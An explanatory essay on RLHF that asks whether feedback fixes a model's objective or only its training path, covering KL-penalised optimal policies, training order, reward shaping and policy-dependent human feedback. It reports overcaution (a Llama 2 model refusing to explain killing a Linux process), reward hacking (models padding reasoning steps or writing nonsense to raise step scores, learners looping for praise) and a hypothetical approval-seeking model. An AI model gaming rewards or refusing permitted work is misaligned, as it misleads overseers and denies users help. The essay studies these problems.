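# Does human feedback set a model's final objective, or the path by which it learns?

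## What human feedback can change during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person picks the better of two answers from a chatbot, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Researchers first tried the method on video games and control problems. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and the makers of Claude and Llama have used it too.

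Most accounts describe human feedback as a target that the model learns to meet by giving the answers people prefer. Feedback also affects which answers the model tries during training, what it learns first and how quickly. It is much less clear whether that influence lasts after training. This matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because developers want to know whether what a model learns early in training persists as it learns more.

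### From a web page to an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible answer. This makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each available action a probability. A reward is a number that grades an action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The thermostat can turn a heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it flips the switch at random, but after many rounds it turns the heater on when the room is cold. For a chatbot, the action is usually a whole answer, which gets a single reward.

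The learning happens through gradient updates. A model's behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge them so that a particular answer becomes more likely. In its basic form the update is:

change in parameters ∝ (how good the answer was) × (direction that makes the answer more likely)

An answer usually counts as good or bad relative to an average answer to the same prompt. Each update moves the model a small step from its current state. In this kind of training, the model learns only about answers it has produced.

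Training runs in stages, and Lambert illustrates what they do by giving two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base has only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. It answers George W. Bush, then continues the text as if it were a web page, with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and a note on the calendar for 2009.

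Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the examples are now prompts with good replies. According to Lambert, developers typically used about 10,000 examples in the period of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After this stage, a model can be expected to answer the question and stop.

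Then people start comparing. Suppose one answer reads "George W. Bush" and another adds the dates of his two terms, and most raters prefer the one with dates. In the recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out for InstructGPT, developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. The standard assumption is that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates push the policy towards a high value of:

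expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. The KL penalty measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and β sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards strange answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers about the president score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing. If all four had scored 0.5, the rewards would not have changed the model. GRPO also gives no credit to an excellent answer that the model never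 wrote.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a larger step where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same penalised objective, whose best policy has an explicit formula. The comparisons can come from a fixed dataset, though, including answers that another model wrote. So DPO and GRPO can share an objective while training the model on quite different answers.

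Tülu 3 405B was trained with SFT, preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its response to the unfinished sentence is Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

Developers use different sequences of training stages. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built its R1 model with a small SFT stage, a long run of reinforcement learning, a second SFT stage and then more reinforcement learning. Some 2026 recipes train ten or so specialist models and merge their skills at the end. The feedback may also change during training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human judgements.

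### Ranking behaviour and moving the learner

A training signal ranks behaviour, which determines what the best policy would be. It also guides the model's updates, but only if it scores the model's current answers differently from one another. A signal can do one of these well and the other badly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguished mathematically between a reward model's accuracy and its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks the way the true preference would. Reward variance is how widely its scores differ among the answers the current policy is likely to give. For example, a reward model might give 0.95 to a clear answer with dates, and between 0.70 and 0.71 to the terse answers the policy nearly always writes. It could rank every pair correctly and still give the policy almost no gradient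 to learn from, because the policy's usual answers all score nearly the same.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance across the initial policy's outputs. Other things equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The paper also proves that, for a simplified kind of policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

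These results concern learning speed, and they leave open whether the slow learner would eventually learn the same behavior as the fast one. In practice, training budgets run out, so a slow learner can easily never get there, but that doesn't show that the two would still differ given enough training. People can also guide how a model learns without setting its objective, for instance by suggesting what it should try while a separate reward defines success.

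### What "the objective" refers to

Arguments about whether feedback sets a model's objective often go wrong because "objective" can mean three things. The training objective is the quantity a training stage is set up to maximise, such as the penalised reward above. The behaviour reached is what the policy does when training stops. The learned goal is what the trained model pursues, including in situations unlike those in training.

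The training objective fairly often fails to match the behaviour people wanted. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) point out that the reward model, policy training and final evaluation are separate, and that developers tend to assume progress on one carries over to the others. Reward models at the time agreed with held-out human choices in at most 60–75% of cases. One well-known result was that a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

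The learned goal is harder to identify. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever internal machinery led to the rewarded action, and does not normally become the trained agent's goal. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash reinforces the parts of it that recognise trash and move towards it. This is an argument about mechanism, and experiments are needed to show how far it holds for today's models. But the distinction between reward and goal is useful even to someone who rejects the conclusion. Two chatbots might both give accurate answers whenever raters can check them, one because it pursues accuracy and the other because it pursues approval. Their training scores could be identical, but they would behave differently on questions that no rater can check.

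### Three claims about where training ends

With those meanings apart, there are three rival claims about what feedback does:

- Feedback fixes the end point. Change what the raters prefer and the final model changes to match. The route there is a detail.
- Feedback changes only speed and order. Good guidance saves time, but with enough training a badly guided model ends up in the same place.
- Many end points satisfy the objective, and the order of training selects among them.

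The two answers can both be true of different kinds of feedback. Feedback that goes into the reward could determine what counts as best, while feedback that only picks the next exercise could affect just the pace of learning. The disagreement is over whether, when the objective is fixed, changing the order of training also influences which solution the model reaches.

Suppose a lab trains a model to be honest, then runs a long stage of reinforcement learning for success at tasks. If training always reaches the same end point, the early honesty training has no lasting effect, and the model's final honesty depends on whether the later objective rewards or penalises it. Early efforts to instil good character would not last, but neither would early mistakes, so it would make more sense to focus on the reward.

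If the order of training affects which model results, the early stage may decide which of several equally high-scoring models the lab gets. It could favour a model that stays honest where nobody can check, but it could equally leave a bad habit that doesn't show up in later scores. Two labs that used the same data and reward, but in a different order, could release models with different goals. Alignment work would then have to cover the sequence of training as well as its targets, and developers might learn something about the finished model by checking it halfway through.

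The answer need not be the same for every property of a model. Any sensible training path should teach a model who was president in 2006, but the path could affect how the model treats requests that the reward doesn't cover.

### Testing for path dependence

Path dependence means that the final model depends on the order or details of training, even when the overall data and objectives are the same. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect some path dependence. SFT uses a fixed set of examples, but reinforcement learning uses whatever the current policy generates, so an earlier stage changes the data that a later reinforcement learning stage trains on. Running the same two stages in the opposite order may therefore produce a different model.

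Path dependence in a weak sense is easy to find. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that the order of two updates leaves a trace in the model's parameters, even when content and total exposure are held fixed. That trace could still make no practical difference, so the test that matters for alignment has to examine behaviour.

Researchers can test this by training two models with the same data and objectives, changing only the order or only the guidance, until both models settle. They then compare the models on prompts like those in training, on prompts unlike those in training, and after giving both the same further training. If the models agree throughout, the path affected only the speed of learning. If they score equally well in training but differ elsewhere, the objective allowed more than one outcome, and the path determined which one each model reached. The comparison after further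 training is useful because two models can behave alike now and still react differently to the next update.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) come close to this design in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly trained model with one billion parameters and made copies that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Both then went through identical SFT, after which they scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Identical DPO for helpfulness then cut refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. GRPO on an arithmetic task also cut refusals more in the web copy, though both copies learned the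 task equally well.

That shows a hidden difference between models that looked alike, but not path dependence, because the two copies had been trained on different text. So Lu and colleagues also trained two copies on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. On three sets of harmful requests, refusal rates fell under DPO by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points for the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points for the copy trained on it first.

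This is good evidence that order mattered in their setting, but several confounds can produce or exaggerate such a gap. The amount of data is the easiest to control, and the swapped-order comparison controls for it. The size of the reordered part relative to the rest of training also matters. In the web-versus-safety comparison, the advantage was 9.1 points when the final window was about 1% of the size of earlier training, and about half a point when it was roughly 0.01%.

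Recency is harder to rule out. What a model learned last often affects its behavior most, and the safety text helped only when it came last. That looks more like forgetting than like an early lesson becoming fixed. But recency can't be the whole explanation, since both copies went through the same 100,000 examples of SFT before the DPO stage. A stricter test would add a much longer shared stage after both orders and check whether the gap remains.

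When training stops early, models that differ only in how fast they learn can appear to have learned different objectives. Lu and colleagues trained each copy with the same DPO recipe, which makes the comparison fair but does not establish that the copies would have remained different with more training.

The random seed sets incidental details such as how the examples are shuffled. Lambert notes that developers need to train with several seeds to get the best result from post-training, so two runs that use the same order can differ noticeably. A difference between orders is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between seeds. Lu and colleagues' main result was well outside the variation among their seeds, but they used only three.

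The objective can also change unintentionally. In this experiment, as in most DPO training, each copy's reference policy was its own SFT model, so the penalty tied each copy to a different starting point. Strictly speaking, the copies therefore had different training objectives, even though they used the same recipe and set of comparisons.

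## When the order of training should not matter, and why it can

Suppose each stage of reinforcement learning starts from the previous stage's model, uses that model as its reference policy, and runs until it finds the best policy available. Each stage's objective then depends on the order of training, but a short proof shows that the final model does not. Order could matter if any of the proof's assumptions fails.

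### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability of that answer, and r(y) the answer's reward. Written out in full, the penalised objective is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Both sums run over all possible answers, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the maximum in full. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same number, c, for every answer:

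r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so only one policy maximizes it.

So the formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times (e to the power 10) as likely relative to the others. With β at 1, it makes the answer only about 2.7 times as likely. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

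Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. They also note that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If two answers tie for the top, any split between them is equally good, so the path of training determines the split. With the KL penalty, the objective determines it, because tied answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy.

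### Two stages in either order

Bayesian updating gives the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first, and the same holds here. Call the starting policy π₀. Train on reward r₁ with π₀ as the reference, then on reward r₂ with the result, π₁, as the reference. Writing ∝ for "proportional to":

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

Swapping r₁ and r₂ leaves the last expression unchanged. A single stage trained on the sum of the two rewards would produce the same expression. If the stages use different values of β, each reward is divided by its own β, and the order of the stages still doesn't affect the result.

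This means that if a lab trains a model first for honesty and then for success at tasks, the honesty training has a lasting effect, but the effect would be the same if that training came second. An early mistake in the reward would last in the same way.

The result depends on updating the reference. If the r₂ stage goes back to π₀ as its reference, its best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r₂/β), and r₁ has disappeared. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse blends of the current policy and a fixed base policy, with a weight α on the current one. Using their blend as the reference for the r₂ stage gives:

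π₂ ∝ π₀ exp((α r₁ + r₂)/β)

The order of training does not matter at α = 1. At α = 0 only the last stage counts, and at values in between the earlier reward counts for less. So even for a perfect optimiser, whether order matters can depend on a setting that looks like an engineering detail.

The drawback of updating the reference every round is that the policy can move very far from where it began, even when the penalty looks strict in each round. Ten rounds of training on the same reward have the same effect as one round with β ten times smaller.

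### Supervised fine-tuning overwrites what it covers

Fan shows that SFT, by contrast, amounts to making the model's distribution of answers match the distribution in the examples. A model that fits the examples perfectly gives each answer as often as it appears in them, regardless of the starting model.

Suppose the SFT examples for some prompt give answer A nine times in ten and answer B once in ten, while a reinforcement learning stage gives B an extra point of reward at β = 0.1. If SFT comes first, reinforcement learning raises the probability of B from 10% to more than 99.9%. If SFT comes last, B returns to 10% and the reward has no lasting effect on that prompt. Similarly, when two SFT stages use the same prompts, the later dataset replaces the earlier one.

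Some order effects remain even with perfect optimisation. They favour the last stage of training, so they are weak evidence that early training locks in a goal. They apply fully only to prompts that the examples cover, and SFT that stops after a few passes through the data will leave some of the earlier stage's effects in place.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

People can also add rewards as hints to speed up learning towards a goal that another reward defines. This is called reward shaping, and it goes wrong easily. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20–50 metres around the start.

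A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a numerical example. The learner loses 1 point for every move, and a hint adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the learner gains 1 point for every round trip and has no incentive to reach the goal.

The lecture takes its title from the paper that solved the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give every state a potential Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state looks, and pay the learner only for changes in it. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the hint is:

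F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. By the theorem, adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. In the cycling example, a step forward now gains 3 and a step back loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the hint.

The proof adds up the hints over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on to s_N. With no discounting and three steps, the total is:

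(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting and N steps the sum collapses in the same way:

total of the hints = γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the potential at the end is zero, each run's shaped total equals its original total minus Φ(s₀), and all policies keep their original ranking. In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

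The potential assigned to final states can change which ending the learner prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential and without discounting, the learner gets 1,000 for reaching the first and 110 for reaching the second, so it prefers the ending with the lower original reward. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right choice.

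Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. Ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that such a hint is equivalent to a different first guess. Many reinforcement learners store a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the total reward to follow. A learner that starts with Q-values based on Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards instead. The first guess stops mattering only if learning continues long enough to correct it.

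### Which feedback meets the condition

Rewarding a learner for changes in an estimate of its progress can leave the optimal policy unchanged, if the estimate, called the potential, is zero at the end. The estimate can come from a person or a model, and it can be wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's score for how far an agent has got with its current subgoal. In a check on a three-state problem, the optimal policy stayed the same even with an adversarial potential 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward.

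Their formula is flawed, however, because it scores the states before and after a step against the same subgoal. When the agent moves on to a new subgoal, the next step starts from a different score, so the terms around the switch don't cancel and the agent can keep a bonus for finishing the old subgoal. Scoring the state after the step against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state check involved no change of subgoal, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

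Potentials that change during training raise a similar issue. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a proof that the guarantee survives such changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. Both positions are reasonable. The terms still cancel if the potential used on arriving at a state is the same number subtracted at the next step, even if Φ changes afterwards. *HarnessMDP* (2026) builds this condition into its definition by giving each time step its own potential.

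Plain approval for each good step fails the condition, as the cyclist example showed. Repeated bonuses also fail it, since they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out.

The failures are easy to find in mathematical reasoning, where some developers use reward models that grade each step of a solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models learned to add unnecessary steps or write nonsense. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many tiny ones to raise the share of correct steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up the step scores made a model produce more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that solved anything. The step scores were supposed to help the models find good solutions,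 but they changed what counted as a good solution.

Comparisons between finished answers, the usual feedback in RLHF, are outside the theorem. They supply the reward that it takes as given.

### Shaped rewards for language models

To apply shaping to a language model, researchers treat the text so far as the state and each new token as an action. A single score for the finished answer then has to guide perhaps hundreds of choices. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) spreads that score over the tokens with a method called Attention Based Credit. Reward models are themselves language models, and their attention weights indicate how much each token contributes to the score. The method gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight.

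Chan and colleagues treat this as potential-based shaping to prove that it preserves the optimal policy. Their potential is the final score times the share of attention so far. At the end of the answer it equals the whole score, not zero, so adding the hints to the original reward doubles every answer's total. Doubling the totals doesn't change which answer scores best, but if the KL penalty stays the same, it has the same effect as halving β. The experiments avoid this problem by holding each answer's total constant, so only the timing of the reward changes.

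The timing made a difference. In training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, Attention Based Credit matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps, and it appeared to settle at a higher level. In single-turn dialogue with a seven-billion-parameter model, the average reward during training was 6.55, against 5.78 for ordinary RLHF, and an automated judge preferred the answers of the model trained with Attention Based Credit 69% of the time. In summarisation the gap was small (9.18 against 9.03).

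Spreading the score evenly over the tokens, which adds no information about which ones mattered, got 6.44 in dialogue. It got 6.60 on the film reviews, worse than the 7.21 for ordinary RLHF.

Chan and colleagues note that both methods would have produced equally good final policies if they had reached the optimum, but that gradient training isn't guaranteed to reach it. Some of the gap may come from settings that suited ordinary RLHF badly, since they did little tuning. Averages over a training run also mix learning speed with final quality. Still, the film-review result is a plausible case of feedback that changed the model without changing the objective.

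Later methods mostly look for better ways to divide the credit. *SCAR* (2025) treats segments of text as participants and uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to split the payoff according to what each one adds. *Length Value Model* derives a potential from a pretrained model of answer length and recommends keeping that model fixed.

*TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using model for the progress it makes between two points in a task. It describes the shaping theorem as support for the form of this reward, not as a full guarantee, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers and the progress estimate is approximate.

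*Tev* (2026) deliberately drops the guarantee. It trains agents on long computer tasks and lets them keep a reward of λ times the progress visible in their final workspace. A run that passes earns 1 + λ, which is always more than a run that fails, but an agent's behaviour is partly random, so its average reward matters. With λ at 0.5, an agent that passes one time in ten and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.15, while one that always gets halfway and never passes averages 0.25. *Tev* acknowledges that such reversals can happen and gives bounds on when they do. Rewarding partial progress may well be worth it when passes are rare, but that reward is then part of the goal.

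### Three answers and a thousand samples

A small example shows how two stages that commute on paper can produce opposite models. A policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One training stage gives a reward of 1 to B and nothing to the others. Another gives a reward of 1 to C and nothing to the others. Both use β = 0.1, and each takes the current model as its reference. The formula gives these probabilities:

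| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After the B stage only | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.00002 |
| After the C stage only | 0.0003 | 0.00009 | 0.9996 |
| After both stages, in either order | 0.0001 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

B ends up twice as likely as C because it started twice as likely and both got the same boost.

Now suppose the model has to learn from its own samples. After the B stage, C has a probability of about 0.00002, so the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 samples is roughly 2%. If it doesn't appear, every sampled answer in the C stage gets zero reward, so nothing is reinforced and the model stays at more than 99.9% B. If the C stage comes first, it pushes B's probability down to 0.00009, so B has about a 9% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. The model will then probably end up almost always answering C.

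Both orders used the same starting model, rewards and β, and the objective has a single best policy that neither run came near. More samples would help, but it would take about 44,000 on average to see C once. Exact gradients, which no one can compute for a real language model, would remove the need to sample C by chance. The policy would still be slow to move towards C, because for a policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the initial push towards C would be about 4,000 times weaker than when C had its original probability of 10%.

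With a somewhat stronger penalty (β = 0.2), the B stage leaves C at about 0.3%, and the chance of seeing C in 1,000 samples rises to 96%. Training on both rewards at once would also help, since B and C are both common at the start. Adding a few SFT examples of C between the stages would help too, but too many would overwrite the preference for B.

### Where the argument breaks down

The example fails because of poor coverage of responses. Fan's derivation assumes that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer the new policy might use, and a probability of 0.00002 satisfies that assumption. But learning from samples requires the answer to appear in them. Fan's experiments on the Qwen3 family of open models fit this explanation. Training methods that should be equivalent made nearly identical updates when the samples covered the relevant answers well, and diverged when coverage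 got worse. Those experiments compared methods, not orders of training, so they support the mechanism but don't measure its effect on order.

Training to convergence is a separate assumption. The objective has a single peak as a function of the answer probabilities, but it is more complicated as a function of the parameters, which are what training adjusts. Razin and colleagues note that this is true even when the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. Training is also slow when reward variance is low, and common algorithms optimise only approximations of the objective. If each stage stops after a fixed number of steps, the result depends on how easy each stage's reward was to learn, starting from where the previous stage ended.

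The derivation also assumes that training can change the probabilities for each prompt independently, which requires enough capacity and no interference between what the model learns on different prompts. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the exact optimal policy. In that case, each stage ends at an approximation, the next stage starts from it, and the errors may differ when the order changes. Because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on medical questions could also alter answers about programming. The KL penalty does little to prevent this if developers compute it only on the current stage's prompts.

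The reward also has to stay fixed. If people judge an action by whether it improves on what the learner usually does, their feedback changes as the learner does, so moving a stage to a different point in training changes its reward. Comparisons can have this problem even when people's tastes never change. In the method that Chen and colleagues study, an answer scores well if it beats the other answers in the sample, so its score depends on what the model currently writes.

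Suppose raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Once answer 2 is common, answer 1 scores best, and once answer 1 is common, answer 3 does. Chen and colleagues prove that if a policy fully updates its reference each round and draws any share of its samples from itself, it will keep cycling near the balanced mixture of the three answers without settling there. If raters instead agree on a clear ranking, fully updating the reference drives the policy towards giving only the top answer.

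They also prove that, by contrast, every starting point leads to the same final policy if the reference stays close enough to a fixed policy and updates are gentle enough. In simulations with preferences built from human ratings, stronger feedback loops led to larger oscillations in the 118 cases with cyclic preferences and to less varied answers in the 4,924 cases with a consistent ranking. The simulated policies only chose among four answers to a prompt, so the simulations left out the interference that a full language model would add.

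Even if all of those assumptions hold, the proof covers only the prompts used in training, because the formula gives one best policy for each of those and none for any others. Many settings of the parameters produce the same answers to the training prompts, so two training orders could both match the formula exactly and still produce models with different learned goals.

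## Human teachers respond to what the learner does now

The proof that order makes no difference assumes a fixed reward, but people who train a learner by hand often don't supply one. A parent claps when a toddler takes a first step, and a year later says nothing when the same child walks across the room. Researchers call this policy-dependent feedback, because the judgment of an action depends on what the learner usually does. The teacher is responding to improvement over the learner's current behavior, so they may praise an action today and criticize it once the learner can do better.

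### The same step by three dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used a virtual dog to test whether people's feedback depends on what the learner currently does. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding, through doing nothing at zero, to praise and treats.

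The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two runs. In the third run every dog made the detour, so all participants judged the same first step from dogs with different histories.

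| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and criticize it otherwise. Feedback in the bad group differed from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both), while the alright and good groups did not differ detectably. The evidence for the difference between groups is stronger than the evidence that the bad dog's average feedback was above zero, which comes from a one-sided test that barely reached significance.

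Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which fatigue alone could explain. But fatigue doesn't explain why one group would praise a step that another group would criticize.

### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm around this habit, called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). It treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

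A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s, assuming the learner then acts as usual. V(s) is the average Q-value in that state, weighted by how often the learner picks each action.

Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. Once the learner nearly always picks the middle action, V rises to about 5 and that action's advantage falls to about 0. Once it nearly always picks the best action, the middle action's advantage is about −5. The ideal feedback for the middle action therefore changes from praise to silence to criticism, even though the totals stay the same.

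COACH uses the basic reinforcement learning update, but a person's feedback replaces the critic, the part of an ordinary actor-critic algorithm that learns to estimate whether things went better or worse than expected. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates follow the gradient of the expected total reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. The advantage is the value of the action minus V, the value of the state. Subtracting V doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so a push of equal strength towards every action cancels out on average.

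So feedback can keep changing sign and still serve a fixed objective. The trainer's idea of good behaviour stays the same, and the feedback points towards it from the learner's current policy. But the guarantee covers only a local optimum, so the starting point can affect where the learner ends up. It also assumes that trainers can judge the current policy accurately by watching it.

The dog experiment fits the advantage model only partly. A dog that always makes the detour does no better or worse than usual by making it again, so the advantage is zero, yet participants gave it −18.3 on average. The model also predicts harsher feedback for the formerly good dog than for the alright one. On average the alright dog received the harsher feedback, though the difference was not significant. People seem to criticise a learner for failing to improve as well as for getting worse.

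MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, giving +1, +4 or −1. COACH credited each signal to what the robot had done about a fifth of a second earlier, to allow for human reaction time. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer used a lure, as animal trainers do. Once the robot had learned to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

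An older algorithm called TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up in parts. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classes TAMER as policy-independent because it treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. MacGlashan and colleagues found a case in which this made a reward discourage the behaviour it followed. They gave the robot a rapid burst of rewards for staying still near the ball, then later a single reward for staying still again, and the robot drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the estimated value of staying below that of moving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The trainer was an expert who knew how COACH worked, so the comparison shows that the failure can happen, but not how common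 it would be among ordinary users.

### Learners that circle for praise

A worse problem arises when a learner tries to maximize the total praise it expects in future. Ordinary people produce rewards with the same flaw as the badly designed one that led the cyclist to ride in circles. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012).

Human trainers often give more reward than punishment, even when the learner performs badly. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and Stone cite, 16 of 18 people did so in the first quarter of training, when the learner was generally at its worst. In earlier experiments with TAMER, positive feedback outweighed negative for 45 of 46 trainers. Eight of them trained Tetris players that couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

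If a loop of actions earns more praise than criticism, a learner that doesn't discount future rewards can collect an unlimited total by repeating it, which is more than any bonus for finishing the task. Mild discounting may not be enough to prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that averages half a point per step is still worth 50 points.

Knox and Stone trained new learners to maximise feedback predicted by models of 19 people's feedback. In the task, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. When later feedback counted as much as immediate feedback, all 19 learners performed as badly as the task allowed, yet they collected more predicted praise per run than learners that maximised only immediate feedback.

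The people in that study had originally taught a short-sighted learner, which may have shaped their feedback. So in a second study, 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze with the discount factor already set. The agents succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. The reward models learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop that gave a net positive reward, as did half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished.

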